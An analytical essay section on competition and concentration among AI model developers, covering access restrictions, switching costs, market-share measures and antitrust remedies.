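Governments have restricted access too. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. An application company that had built its product on Fable 5 was affected much as it would have been if Anthropic had chosen to withdraw the model.

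A developer's security restrictions can still help it compete. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of an August 2026 report by *The Information*, says that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's cybersecurity abilities, but that developers don't have to weaken the models inside their own products. If Anthropic's security product can use the full model and a competitor's can't, the competitor is at a disadvantage even if Anthropic's concern about hackers is sincere.

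Besanson analyses a similar case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 12 partners could use in April 2026. In his economic model, a developer profits more from withholding a better AI model when the gap in ability is larger and more customers are excluded. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic had published its reasons and committed to a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. Besanson accepts such conditions as evidence of a genuine safety measure.

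Developers also restrict access to prevent copying. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies allegedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing the accounts involved. A former Anthropic researcher cited by 龙 thinks it is basically impossible to prevent customers from training models on Claude's answers. If so, a developer determined to stop copying might have to withhold its best model from customers.

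Usage rules can also affect a whole line of business. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports programmers' complaints that a "blanket category rule" blocks even work that clients commissioned.

Some investors have warned application companies that Anthropic may reserve its best technology for its own products. That would be expensive, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. Withholding a model from a few competitors would cost much less and seems the more realistic danger.

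### How customers protect themselves

An application company can limit the damage from losing access to the best model by being ready to use another. Suppose it earns a profit of $50 million a year with the best model and would earn $42 million with the next best, after a one-time cost of $10 million to adapt its product. Losing access to the best model would cost it $50 million over five years, or a fifth of its profit. If its clients insist on the best model, it could lose nearly all of its profit.

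Being able to switch also gives the company some bargaining power while it stays. If its supplier's prices or poor service would make it more than $50 million worse off over those five years, it has a reason to leave. That limit falls as rival models improve and switching gets cheaper.

Large software companies are taking similar precautions. Microsoft added Claude to its office products alongside OpenAI's models, which made it less dependent on OpenAI. Microsoft and Meta both want to rely less on outside AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026). But both companies develop AI themselves, so most customers can't follow their example very far.

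According to 卜, the launch of Claude Design led several startup founders to look seriously at cheaper open-weight models. These models offer more protection against a sudden loss of access, because a company can keep running a copy it has downloaded. But the company may still have to find another supplier if the developer stops releasing new versions, and licences can exclude competitors. Meta's licence for its Llama models didn't cover companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which ruled out other large social networks.

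An application company gets the most control by training its own model, as Harvey's and Cursor's projects show, but this makes sense only if the company has enough work to recover the cost. Small application companies will probably have to rely on competition between AI developers.

### Why the number of developers might fall

That competition may not last. Korinek and Vipra argue that training costs are rising so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled each year. If developers' combined profits before training costs grow more slowly than this spending, some will have to leave the market.

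Suppose those profits start at $100 billion a year and double annually, while the cost of training a competitive model starts at $10 billion and triples:

| Year | Profits before training costs | Cost of one competitive model | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| 2 | $200 billion | $30 billion | 6 |
| 3 | $400 billion | $90 billion | 4 |
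| 4 | $800 billion | $270 billion | 2 |

If profits quadrupled each year instead, the number would rise to 13 in the second year. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

They also compare AI developers with online platforms, many of which went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or two companies came to dominate. User habits could similarly concentrate the AI market. Network effects seem weaker in AI than on those platforms, because one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT. User data can improve a model, but it isn't the main reason models get better, and extra data may help a lagging developer more than the leader.

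Głowicka and Málek are more worried about this kind of feedback. They cite a theoretical study by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which markets with two competitors easily tip towards one, after which neither has much reason to innovate. They add that AI companies have not yet provided evidence of how large these effects are.

A stronger reason for concern is that AI can help develop better AI. The developer with the best internal model may improve its next one faster than its competitors can, and so extend its lead. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, this could end in a monopoly. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's strategy, described earlier, suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously.

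So far, developers have struggled to keep their leads. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. But matching an old model is easier than matching the current best, and Google was still well behind in the GDPx tests.

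### What the current figures measure

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of 1,149 for the use of models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. This is about as concentrated as a market with nine equal firms. It is far below the threshold of 1,800, but other measures give very different results:

| Measure | Largest share | HHI |
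|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |
| Leading models released, by developer, 2025 | – | About 490 |
| Businesses' use of model APIs | Anthropic, 32% | At least 2,049 |
| AI coding tools | Claude Code, 54% | At least 2,916 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | 63% for the top three firms | 1,410 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips, 2025 | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |

The figures for business APIs and coding tools are minimums calculated from market shares that Besanson cites. The API figure is the sum of the squared shares of Anthropic (32 percent), OpenAI (25 percent) and Google (20 percent). The coding tools figure includes only Claude Code. The other figures are from Akimitsu.

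OpenRouter is an unusual sample because it appeals to people who like to switch between models. It leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT or buys Claude directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models account for about 66 percent of its activity, which is probably far above their share of worldwide customer spending. Measuring usage instead of revenue also gives cheap models more weight. If one developer supplies 20 percent of tokens at $10 per million and another supplies 80 percent at 50 cents per million, the first has 83 percent of the revenue.

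The business API figure is therefore a better guide to how much choice most application companies have, even though it is older. It suggests that the market is highly concentrated but has at least three suppliers.

The cloud figure matters because many developers rent computing power from the same few companies. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several models may depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier. An application company that uses two models to protect itself could lose both if they run in the same data centres. Akimitsu finds the most concentration further up the supply chain, in chip packaging, chipmaking machines and certain minerals, which US competition law largely cannot reach.

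None of these figures measures how many industries the same companies lead. Suppose there are ten industries of equal size, each with many tiny competitors and three leading firms that each have 20 percent of the market. The HHI in each industry is about 1,200 whether the leaders are 30 different firms or the same three. But each leader has 2 percent of the ten industries' combined revenue if there are 30 of them, and 20 percent if there are three.

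Market shares also leave out payments to suppliers. An industry of 20 equally sized application companies has an HHI of only 500, even if they all pay 40 percent of their revenue to the same developer.

Tracking a developer's reach would require knowing its share of sales in each industry and how much it collects from application companies there. The published accounts of Anthropic's filing don't break down its revenue this way.

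### Which remedies fit which harms

Different forms of concentration need different remedies, and some remedies would sacrifice the savings that make a general model useful:

| Remedy | Harm it addresses best | Savings it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access terms | A developer favouring its own product in an industry | Few, unless the rules delay new products |
| Separation of models from applications | Favouritism, and the same developers leading many industries | Pooled experience and joint design, but not shared training |
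| Merger review | A developer buying competitors or scarce assets | Those specific to the blocked merger |
| Data portability | Customers' dependence on one developer | Almost none |

Besanson recommends requiring developers to offer equal access terms under conditions such as high switching costs and evidence of discrimination. These developers would have to give competitors service about as good as they give their own products, keep records of how their assistants choose between tools, and offer similar customers similar terms. A developer that withheld a model would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for a wider release. It could still restrict access for real safety reasons.

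Charging competitors the same API price as its own legal division isn't enough to guarantee that a developer competes fairly. Suppose a task costs the developer $2 to run, and it charges both its legal division and its competitors $8. If the developer sells its legal product for $7 per task, the division loses $1 on paper, but the company makes $5. A competitor that matches the $7 price actually loses $1. A regulator would therefore have to look at the developer's prices to law firms as well as its API prices.

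Separation would bar a developer from selling its own applications. Besanson treats it as a last resort because it "destroys economies of scope", but this seems too strong. Independent companies that rent the same model still share its training cost, so separation would lose only the benefits that renting can't achieve, such as pooled experience and charging one profit margin instead of two.

A more practical problem is deciding which products to restrict. A rule could stop Anthropic from selling a legal plug-in, but the company's general application can also review contracts once a lawyer gives it the right files. To keep developers out of the legal market altogether, a regulator might have to separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's models, which would leave users much worse off.

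Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive market as one where each layer, from chips to applications, has many rivals and no company operates in more than one layer. They also argue that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it later, which is a reason to act early. But their ideal would rule out a company's entry into another layer even when that entry lowers prices.

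Merger review works best when a developer buys a company it already competes with. If two companies with market shares of a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. When a developer with no legal business buys a company with 20 percent of the legal software market, the increase is 2 × 0 × 20 = 0. Regulators could still object that the developer controls a model its new competitors need, but the usual HHI calculation wouldn't show that one company was entering many industries through acquisitions.

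Companies can also avoid a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of another developer, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay $650 million for a licence. Merger review doesn't apply to products that developers build themselves, which include most of the industry products they have launched so far.

Data portability would let a customer take its records and settings to another supplier. This would remove only some of the difficulty of switching because, as Marciniak notes, companies also adapt their working methods, security processes and staff skills to one provider. Common API standards, which Korinek and Vipra suggest, would reduce some of the remaining difficulty.

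They also suggest making developers keep some data in separate silos. This could reassure a drug company that its AI supplier wouldn't use the company's records to develop a competing drug. But it would stop the developer from pooling what its model learns in different businesses.

None of these remedies does much about the rising cost of training. Requiring developers to share research, or paying for public research, could help other developers catch up, although sharing methods may spread dangerous abilities. A remedy that took away too much profit could reduce the number of developers. Głowicka and Málek compare AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies pay for research because they expect a temporary monopoly if it succeeds.

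### Where the authorities stand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, expected it to demand information within weeks. The investigation seems to be mainly about risks to consumers, which *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) and *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) both describe as its focus. The second article also mentions alleged unfair or deceptive practices, but neither describes an inquiry into how developers treat application companies.

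An earlier FTC study was closer to the subject. In January 2024 the agency began to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, its staff published a report that raised concerns about access to computing power and talent, switching costs, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority set out principles for the market in 2023. In 2024 it warned that companies could restrict access to important inputs, use their position in other markets to distort competition in models, and extend their power through partnerships. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a full review under UK merger rules.

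The most suitable existing law is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which prohibits designated "gatekeepers" from favouring their own services in certain ways. Korinek and Vipra think it could cover AI developers whose models become platforms for other companies' products. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers. A month later it opened a competition case over Meta's rules for other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp. These actions concern how AI companies rent computing power and reach customers. They don't require a developer to give competing application companies the same service as its own products.
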